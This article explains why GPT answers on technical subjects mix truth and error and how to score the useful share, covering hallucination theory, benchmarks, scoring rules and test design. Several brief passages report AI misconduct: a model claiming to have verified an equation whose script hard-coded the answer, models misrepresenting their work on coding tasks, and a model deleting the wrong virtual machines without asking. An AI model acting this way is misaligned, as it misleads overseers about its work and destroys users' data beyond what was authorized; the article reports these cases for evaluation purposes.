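# How far GPT answers on technical subjects can be trusted, and how to measure the useful share

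## What the question is and why wrong answers look like right ones

GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, and ChatGPT is the chatbot through which most people use them. Programmers, engineers, doctors, lawyers and students ask ChatGPT and competitors such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini technical questions. The replies mix correct and incorrect statements, all in the same fluent, confident prose. Deciding how far to trust them therefore depends partly on measuring what share is useful, on which questions and by what standard.

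Someone who asks why a database keeps locking up usually can't spot a wrong answer, because that takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. With a human adviser, they can look for other signs of error, such as hesitation or clumsy use of the field's terms. A language model gives few of these signs, and its spelling and grammar are nearly faultless whether or not the content is right.

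### The Stack Overflow ban

The first large case came from Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer programmers' questions and readers vote on the answers. In early December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted their post, which said the average rate of correct answers was "too low". The low rate did so much damage, the moderators explained in a passage that Willison (2022) copied to his blog, because the answers took almost no effort to produce and "typically look like they might be good". Many posters lacked the expertise or the will to check the answers first, and finding a fault often took a detailed read by somebody who knew the subject. The volunteers could not keep up with the thousands of answers that arrived.

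Before ChatGPT, a long and orderly answer was some evidence that its author had made an effort, since few people write three careful paragraphs about something they know nothing about. That evidence lost most of its value within a week of ChatGPT's release. A member of the Python programming language's forum started the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* by complaining that the chatbot was good at "emulating the form of a good answer without necessarily having the substance".

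Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers has outlasted the model that prompted it. The July 2026 version of the site's *Policy* (2026) covers all generative AI, even when people use it only to reword their own answers. The stated reason is still that the average rate of correct answers is too low. The wording has barely changed since 2022, so it is poor evidence about current models. It also includes no figure, though researchers at Purdue University later graded ChatGPT's answers to the site's questions one by one. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban's effects, compared the site with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow received more upvotes, but users posted fewer questions and answers. Upvotes record what readers thought of an answer, and it is in doubt here whether readers can judge answers reliably.

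### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred such steps. At each step the model calculates the probabilities using billions of numerical parameters, which its developers set by training, without looking anything up in a list of facts.

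Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its sources. None of that text is labelled "true" or "false", as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Errors in spelling and bracket matching disappear as models grow because both follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be predicted from other text.

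Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample answers, have people or other models score its replies, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and automatic scorers trained on their ratings pick up the same preference. Language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and often mark fluent errors as correct. This training can therefore reward a wrong answer that looks good, unless somebody checks whether it is true.

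Invented citations fit that description. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of freely downloadable models, from different stages of training, on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups, and a control that asked only for a longer answer did not account for it. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that the scoring caused this, because a model that simply follows the instruction to cite something would behave the same way, and the study did not vary the rewards during training. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

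Reasoning models extend this basic procedure by generating working before the reply, which lets them try an approach and correct it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reached 1. However, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that longer working creates more chances to make errors as well as to correct them. Many systems can also search the web or run code, so they can look up or calculate an answer instead of recalling it. Searching helps when it finds the right page, but the model can still answer when the search finds nothing.

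### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The same procedure generates true and false statements, so the word is misleading in suggesting a malfunction. An abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed grading method, which developers use to compare models. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

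The best-known account of why hallucinations arise and persist is that of Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It begins with a comparison between producing statements and judging them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and ask of each whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and otherwise reject it. A model that fitted its training text well and generated only valid statements would make a good judge. So wherever judging is hard, a well-fitted model must also generate errors, and the paper proves how many:

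error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, since every right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. With both terms small, the formula gives an error rate of roughly twice the misjudged share, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

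The second step concerns facts that no pattern predicts. A judge can rely only on the training text for these, and a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much that text left out. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species noted only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about a fifth. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Einstein's birthday appears often enough to be safe, but a birthday mentioned only in a single obituary is at risk. Technical subjects are full of facts mentioned that rarely, such as the default timeout in one version of a software library or the number of a subsection in a statute.

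Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, which would prevent these errors. The third step of the argument is that most benchmarks instead reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which beats the zero for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even at the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a passable answer containing a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to such scores will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers in the main benchmarks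 and stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering.

OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

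Those two models differ in many ways besides their scoring. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an experiment by training the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under two reward schemes. When an abstention was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, the model almost never abstained, and it averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong across four benchmarks without search. When an abstention was scored as neutral, the model averaged 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. The neutral scoring cut wrong answers by two thirds but also lowered right answers by nearly six percentage points. So the scoring does produce guessing, at least in a model of that size.

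### What the account leaves out

The main objection to having a model abstain when it is unsure is that it also withholds right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that good calibration does not enable a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that attached 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly. A randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, in line with published measurements on real models. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. When the 71% figure was raised to 85%, the top of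 the usual published range, the model still had to withhold about 28%.

Models give some wrong answers with high certainty, so an instruction to abstain when unsure would not catch them. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of wrong answers to questions on which the models had the relevant knowledge, depending on the model and the method. Instead of having models abstain, Yona and colleagues would have them give the doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful, which keeps the right answers available but leaves more work to the reader.

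*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) raises a broader objection and blames the transformer, the network design behind these models. It argues that a transformer must always continue the text and has no internal means of withholding an answer, so better scoring may make false answers rarer but cannot remove their cause. The claim that it cannot withhold an answer is hard to reconcile with a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA. Ackermann and Emanuilov would reply that the abstention is only a learned pattern of words. That may be true, but a reader only needs the model to abstain on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Yona and colleagues ask how well it can do that.

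The argument about rare facts also needs a qualification, because a model may store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the passage leading up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts. The models were then asked about the same facts as plain questions, in different wordings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played here). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Much of what looks like missing knowledge is therefore stored but hard to recall, and more reasoning recovers a good part of it. However, facts from Wikipedia are more likely to be stored than obscure technical details. A setting that one changelog mentions once may not be stored at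 all, and the original argument still applies to such facts.

### Why no single figure exists

These results already rule out a general answer to how often GPT is right. GPT-5 gave different results on the same facts with and without reasoning. Naboulsi's citation experiment showed that the wording of the request also matters. Rankings vary by field too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions from six broad fields, and the top models in those fields came from three different companies.

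The choice of questions can change a score more than the choice of model. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, which tied for the highest score at the time. But Jackson and colleagues had filtered the set to be hard for leading models, so 39% is a poor guide to GPT-5's accuracy on the questions people ordinarily ask.

The same model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on what counts as useful. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and under the graders' guide "25" is only partially correct. A student comparing fuels could use 25, while an engineer calculating a plant's heat balance might need the decimal.

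## Deciding what counts as a useful answer

An evaluator measuring what share of GPT's answers is useful must first decide what counts as one answer. A reply about a database that keeps locking up might contain four hundred words, including fifteen factual statements and, at the end, a command to run. The evaluator could grade the whole reply, check each statement, or run the command to see whether the locking stops, and the same reply can pass one of these tests and fail another.

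### The unit: answer, claim or outcome

Grading whole answers works well for short questions with one right reply, such as the heating value of coke. A long reply usually mixes true and false statements. Failing it for a single false statement gives a careful explanation with one slip the same score as nonsense, while overlooking small slips requires someone to define how small they must be.

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report released with the model, describes one way to count claims. OpenAI's o3 model listed every factual claim in a reply that was relevant to the question. Further runs of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. This method measures how much of a long reply is right, but it gives every claim the same weight. A reply that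 makes fourteen true statements about how locks work and one false statement about which command releases them scores 93%, even though the asker still can't release the lock. The method also doesn't lower a reply's score for leaving out a warning it should have included.

The task's outcome, such as whether the program runs or the repair works, is often the measure closest to what the asker wants. Checking it requires something to try the answer on, and a careless check can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. The script had assigned the known target value instead of obtaining it from the integral. Anyone who only compared the script's output with the expected number would have accepted the result.

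A model's report of what it did is no substitute for checking the work. When OpenAI gave models coding tasks that contained an obstacle, o3 misrepresented what it had done 47% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, did so 17% of the time. OpenAI chose situations in which earlier models had behaved badly, so these rates don't describe ordinary programming.

For code that somebody can run, it is normally best to score the outcome. Scoring individual claims suits an explanation that the reader will build on, provided the evaluator marks in advance which claims are essential to the reader.

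### Correct answers that don't help, and wrong ones that do

A response can be true without fully answering the question. It may accurately explain what a database lock is to someone who asked how to remove one, or give the right setting without mentioning that the server needs a restart. In mathematics, a proof can be correct yet settle only a trivial reading of the problem. This distinction matters in tests on the Erdős problems, a well-known collection of open questions.

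Length can also make a correct answer less useful, and the ranking of models may depend on how heavily an evaluator counts it. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, graders mark each reply against a list of criteria. A longer reply has more chances to meet them, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main version of the test, it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and raises the scores of shorter replies at the same rate. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's averaged 2,904, so the adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score to 50.9 and GPT-5's to 57.7. The deduction is a judgement about what readers want, and a reader who needs the extra detail would be right to prefer the unadjusted score.

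A wrong answer can still be useful. A programmer hunting for a memory leak may get a reply that names the wrong function as the cause but mentions a profiling tool she has never heard of. If she finds the leak with that tool, the reply was useful, although a grader with an answer key would mark it wrong. A scale that allows for such cases needs more than two grades, and the one below has five, with examples for the question "How do I find out what is locking my PostgreSQL database?"

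| Grade | What the asker can do with the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Act on it unchanged | A working query that lists the blocked sessions and the sessions blocking them |
| Usable after a small repair | Fix a visible fault in a few minutes | The query uses a column name from an old version, and the error message points to it |
| Useful only as a lead | Take a term or an idea and look further | The query fails, but the reply mentions the system view that lists locks |
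| Useless | Nothing | A general account of why databases need locks |
| Harmful | End up worse off than with no reply | Advice to restore last night's backup, which wipes out today's orders |

An answer's grade depends on who is asking. An engineer who notices a wrong unit conversion can easily fix it, but the same error may harm a student who misses it. An evaluator should therefore describe the asker before grading, including how much they know and whether they can test the answer.

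The useful share also depends on how strict the evaluator's standard is. If 50 replies in 100 are usable as they stand and another 15 need a small repair, the useful share is 50% by the strict standard and 65% by the looser one. Publishing the count for every grade lets readers apply their own standard. It also keeps harmful replies visible, which an average would hide even though good answers elsewhere don't undo the harm. The GPT-5.6 card describes another incident, in which a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them and cleaned up three others without asking, killing active processes and possibly destroying unsaved work.

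### Four scores from the same hundred replies

Most benchmarks use coarser grades. In AA-Omniscience, which includes the coke question, Jackson and colleagues grade replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Call the counts C, P, W (for wrong) and D (for declined). Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, 10 partly right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 10.

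| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + P + W + D) | 60/100 = 60% |
| Precision when answering | C / (C + W) | 60/80 = 75% |
| Hallucination rate | W / (P + W + D) | 20/40 = 50% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + D) | 60 − 20 = 40 |

Precision when answering excludes the questions a model declined, so a model can raise it by attempting only easy ones. It also depends on whether partial answers count as attempts. Including the ten partial answers would lower precision from 75% to 67% (60 of 90).

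The hallucination rate is the easiest of the four to misread. The 50% here means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. Only 20 in 100 of all its answers were false. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Other evaluators define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking without web access had an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA, meaning that it answered 40% of all questions wrongly. The formula in the table would give a rate of 40/45, or 89%. In the same section of its report, OpenAI also uses "hallucination rate" for the share of individual claims that contain an error. These three rates can't be compared with one another.

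The net score discourages guessing, but a model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. That fits someone who loses as much from an error as they gain from a correct reply. It overstates the loss for a hobbyist who tries a wrong command on a spare computer, and greatly understates it for an engineer who orders the wrong grade of steel.

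The proposal by Kalai and colleagues to deduct points for wrong answers leads to a scoring rule that covers all these cases. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives q − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when q is above t, so the best strategy for a model is to decline whenever its confidence is below t.

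At t = 0 a wrong answer loses no points, so the rule just measures accuracy. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5, as in the net score, three points at t = 0.75, and nine at t = 0.9. If partial answers count as zero, the hundred replies above score 60 − 3 × 20 = 0 points at t = 0.75 and 60 − 9 × 20 = −120 at t = 0.9.

The total reaches zero at exactly 0.75 because that is the model's precision when answering. For any set of replies, the points from right answers cancel the deductions when t equals this precision, C/(C + W). Precision when answering is therefore the strictest threshold at which acting on all the model's answers is no worse than having none. Someone who needs more certainty should check the answers before using them or use another source.

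The choice of t depends on an estimate of how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer wastes an hour and a right one saves twenty minutes, the ratio is 3 and t is 0.75. The harm depends heavily on how soon someone notices the error. A misspelled function name stops a program at once, whereas a wrong rounding rule can go unnoticed in an accounting system for a year.

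The choice of t can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. At t = 0.5 the larger model scores higher, 15 against −4. At t = 0.75 the smaller model scores higher, −56 against −65, because it answers far fewer questions. Both of those scores are below zero, so a person with that much to lose from a wrong answer would do better to use neither model on such questions without a search tool.

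The rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad. An evaluator who uses the five-grade scale can instead give each grade its own value, perhaps a fraction of a point for a lead and a large deduction for harm. These values are a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should publish them with the result.

### How errors in claims add up

A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most long replies. If a reply makes n claims and each has probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability (1−e)^n. So

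chance of at least one error = 1 − (1−e)^n

At an error rate of 1% per claim, a reply with ten claims has a 10% chance of containing an error. With fifty claims the chance is 39%, and with a hundred it is 63%.

OpenAI's August 2025 measurements of ChatGPT can be used to test this formula on real use. OpenAI gave several models web browsing and ran them on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A model grader, also with web access, checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI published the share of claims that were incorrect, the average number of correct claims per reply, and the share of replies with at least one major error. The fourth column below shows the formula's prediction based on the first two figures.

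| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per reply | Predicted replies with any error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per reply with an error rate of 4.5%, which implies about 7.5 claims per reply in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5). The measured figure is a sixth of that, and the other models show a similar gap.

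The gap exists partly because the claim figure includes minor and major errors, while the reply figure includes only major ones. A reply that gets a publication date wrong by a day could raise the claim figure but not the reply figure. If errors were independent, about one in seven would have to be major to produce the 4.8%, which is quite plausible.

Errors also tend to cluster. When a model misidentifies the user's software version, several statements in its reply will be wrong, while other replies contain no errors. But clustering can hardly explain the whole gap. At these rates, 100 replies contain about 34 wrong claims. If all of them were in five replies, each would have about seven, which is nearly every claim in an average reply. Severity probably accounts for much of the gap, but the published figures do not separate the two causes.

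The claim rate understates the risk to someone reading a long technical answer, because one wrong step can ruin a procedure. The formula usually overstates that risk, because it ignores how errors cluster and counts trivial slips. The most informative figure is the share of replies with an error that would change what the reader does, and an evaluator has to count those replies directly.

The percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When people independently judged the claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, 25% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the error rates themselves, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on every model. The prompts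 also covered the full range of what people ask ChatGPT, so the figures may not hold for technical questions.

### What OpenAI has measured since

The August 2025 figures are out of date. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Lyubimova reported the new results on the news site Aigazine. GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of replies, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

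These figures are not comparable with the August ones, so they don't show that claim errors fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The December comparison also included GPT-5 Thinking, with errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of replies. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for the same model. Its claim error rate fell by three quarters while its reply error rate rose by half, so the prompts, the grading or the model version must have changed. Only comparisons within one round of testing are safe. In the December round, GPT-5.2 Thinking had about a fifth fewer replies with a major error than GPT-5 Thinking.

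By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test, described in the GPT-5.6 card, based on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. The same test is the only one under the hallucination heading in two OpenAI documents from that October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

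This set of conversations is a good test of whether a new model has stopped making known mistakes. It can't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, because ChatGPT made a mistake in every conversation in the set. OpenAI warns that error rates in ordinary use should be much lower than in this set.

OpenAI also tests models in a way that is closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model write new responses to replace the last reply in recent ChatGPT conversations, then used another model to label them. OpenAI found 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% less misreporting of finished work. It described fabricated facts as very rare overall, but said the labeling model was less precise in that category.

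Relative improvements don't show what share of answers is useful. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a third-party site that tracks companies' statements, records OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. A cut of that size could take the error rate from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%, and a doctor would treat the two resulting models very differently.

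The most prominent recent hallucination figures probably measure how often a model makes false claims about what it can do, such as offering to send an email when it has no access to email, rather than how often its technical answers are wrong. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. The page lists these figures among the alignment results and describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed Astra's 4.2% to 2% around the launch and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gave hardly any details of the benchmark, not even the number of test items.

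## Choosing the questions to test with

Readers can't tell whether 4.2% is a good result on OpenAI's hallucination benchmark without knowing which questions it contains. The choice of questions also affects the result when people test GPT for themselves. Textbook questions will produce a higher useful share than questions GPT answered badly last month, even with the same model and equally careful grading.

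### How selection moves the result

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what models do when a user disputes an answer. To find out how many of the disputed answers were correct, they asked each of 14 models 70 factual questions, without search or other tools. Two model graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, rated 95.5% and 96.6% of the 980 first answers correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with those ratings.

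The questions were easy ones with a single correct answer, ten from each of seven fields, including health, law and science. GPT-5.2 helped to write them, and a model asked for a question with one clear answer will probably choose a well-known fact. (Alnasser and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 did not answer the questions, yet they list it among the 14 models.) Five of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even if those five made all 44 or so errors that the stricter grader found, they still got about 87% of their 350 answers right. The 96% is therefore good evidence about ordinary factual questions, but poor evidence about whether a model can diagnose a specific fault, such as why a particular server keeps dropping connections.

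At the other extreme, OpenAI tests models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so an earlier model had failed in every one. The set also leaves out errors that looked right to the user, which may be more dangerous. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI plots the error rates in a chart and describes them in the text without giving numbers.

A set of past failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Replies vary from one run to the next, so the old model would get some of the flagged questions right on a second attempt, and a new model that was no better would appear to have fixed some of the old model's mistakes. A fair comparison runs both models afresh on the same conversations, which removes part of this advantage. But if many of the conversations came from the older model, the set still concentrates on that model's weak spots. OpenAI says only that they came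 from "prior models".

Question difficulty has a large effect on scores, even within one family of tests. After OpenAI corrected a misconfiguration in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. The choice of question set can also change how two models compare. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench but 0.3 points above it on HealthBench Professional, which covers use by clinicians. OpenAI links GPT-6 Sol's lower HealthBench score to its much shorter answers.

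### Questions with something missing

Benchmark questions are usually complete, whereas people often leave out something the answer depends on, such as the version of their software. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions. They wrote a second version of each of 142 factual questions, leaving out the person or thing it was about but keeping the same reference answer. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Because they compared two versions of the same question, differences in difficulty between questions could not distort the result. They also preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before scoring any replies.

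The five models have freely downloadable weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Sadi and colleagues ran them with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the leading commercial models.

| Outcome | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
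| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

About a third of the models' responses were requests for the missing information, and the rest were guesses. The last row could mislead by itself, because the models attempted different questions in the two columns. But in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, its answer went from right to wrong 97 times and from wrong to right only 20 times, so the missing context did cause errors. The effect varied a good deal between models. Gemma 3 27B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

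The wording of the answers rarely gave readers any warning. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

Leaving out the whole subject of a question removes more information than most everyday omissions do. An engineer who forgets to give her database version has still described the problem, and a model can often guess the rest. The 13-point rise therefore doesn't show how much missing context worsens answers in technical work. It is still a good reason to test GPT on questions as people type them, since a tidied-up version may get a better answer than the person asking would have received.

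The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to count a request for clarification. Counting every such request as wrong would raise the share of wrong answers to incomplete questions from 34.5% to 68.2%. Both of the study's raters at first marked many of these requests as wrong. Sadi and colleagues noticed this before the final analysis and relabelled 247 replies. They recommend scoring requests for clarification as a separate outcome.

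Their results on specialist subjects are harder to interpret. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones, but the two groups came from different sources. The general questions came from TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, and from the geography part of MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions. Just over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose writers designed them to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. The rest came from the medical and legal parts of MMLU. A model might do worse on the specialist group because the subjects are obscure or because many of the questions were written to mislead it.

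Error rates differed greatly by source even among general questions. On the complete versions, the models got 18.4% of attempted TriviaQA questions wrong and 64.4% of the geography ones. Much of that difference arose because fourteen of the MMLU questions were copied without the list of options they referred to ("Which of the following..."). Without those fourteen, the error rate was 28.6% on general questions and 54.5% on specialist ones, so the missing options do not explain the gap between the two groups. But the study cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the source. An evaluator who wants to compare GPT on databases and on statistics should take both sets of questions from the same source.

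### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Old public benchmarks such as TriviaQA (2017) and MMLU (2021) are especially exposed, because people copy their questions into papers, code repositories and web pages that developers later collect as training text. Sadi and colleagues planned to add 30 questions from after the models' training cutoff but did not run them, so their study does not compare old questions with new ones.

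OpenAI has published such a comparison in computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Because the original flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, according to OpenAI's launch page. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol fell from 81.7% to 5.5%.

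Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, and the original test appears to give credit for partial progress towards an attack, while the new figures count only working attacks. To measure the effect of contamination alone, an evaluator needs new questions that are as hard as the old ones. With a benchmark of calculations, for example, she can change the numbers in twenty questions and see whether the model does worse. Its score should hardly change if it can do the calculations, but if it has memorized the answers, it will repeat the old ones.

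The simplest protection is to use unpublished questions. First Proof, a test of research mathematics, uses problems whose solutions were not public when the models tried them. An engineer can use questions about her own systems or write new ones from scratch. The underlying facts can be public, as long as the question has not been published with its answer.

Questions about very recent facts are also new, but for a model without search they test whether it admits that it doesn't know, since it cannot know about a software release that came after its training. A model with search may find a public benchmark's answer key during the test, even if the key was not in its training data. Private questions avoid that problem too, provided the evaluator doesn't post them online. Depending on the account's settings, the provider may also use her test conversations for training, so she should check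 those settings first and write some new questions for each later round.

### Own questions or a public benchmark

Public benchmarks offer hundreds or thousands of questions with reference answers, and other people have usually run the main models on them. Someone choosing among ten models can save a lot of work by starting there. But the people who build a benchmark choose its questions for their own reasons. Jackson and colleagues, for example, filtered AA-Omniscience for difficulty.

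A user's own questions cover the right subjects at the right difficulty, and they leave out the details that the user usually leaves out. But there are rarely more than a few hundred of them, so small differences between models may be due to luck. Each question also takes time to grade, and the result applies only to that user or team. It makes sense to use benchmarks to narrow the choice to two or three models, and then use one's own questions to decide between them.

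The most relevant benchmark is often a better guide than the best-known one. OpenAI found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other unpublished health tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench sets did. A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing leading models once they all score near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a better model could not score higher.

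### A hundred questions for one engineer

Suppose an engineer uses GPT for databases, networking and statistics and wants to test it on 100 questions. She exports three months of conversations and lists every technical question in them. When GPT failed, she probably asked again in different words, so a list of all her messages would overrepresent the problems GPT failed on. To avoid this, she keeps only the first message about each problem.

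Her history also lacks the questions she never asked GPT because she expected a bad answer. That is fine if she wants to know what share of the answers she gets now is useful. If she is considering GPT for more of her work, she should add questions from support tickets and emails to colleagues.

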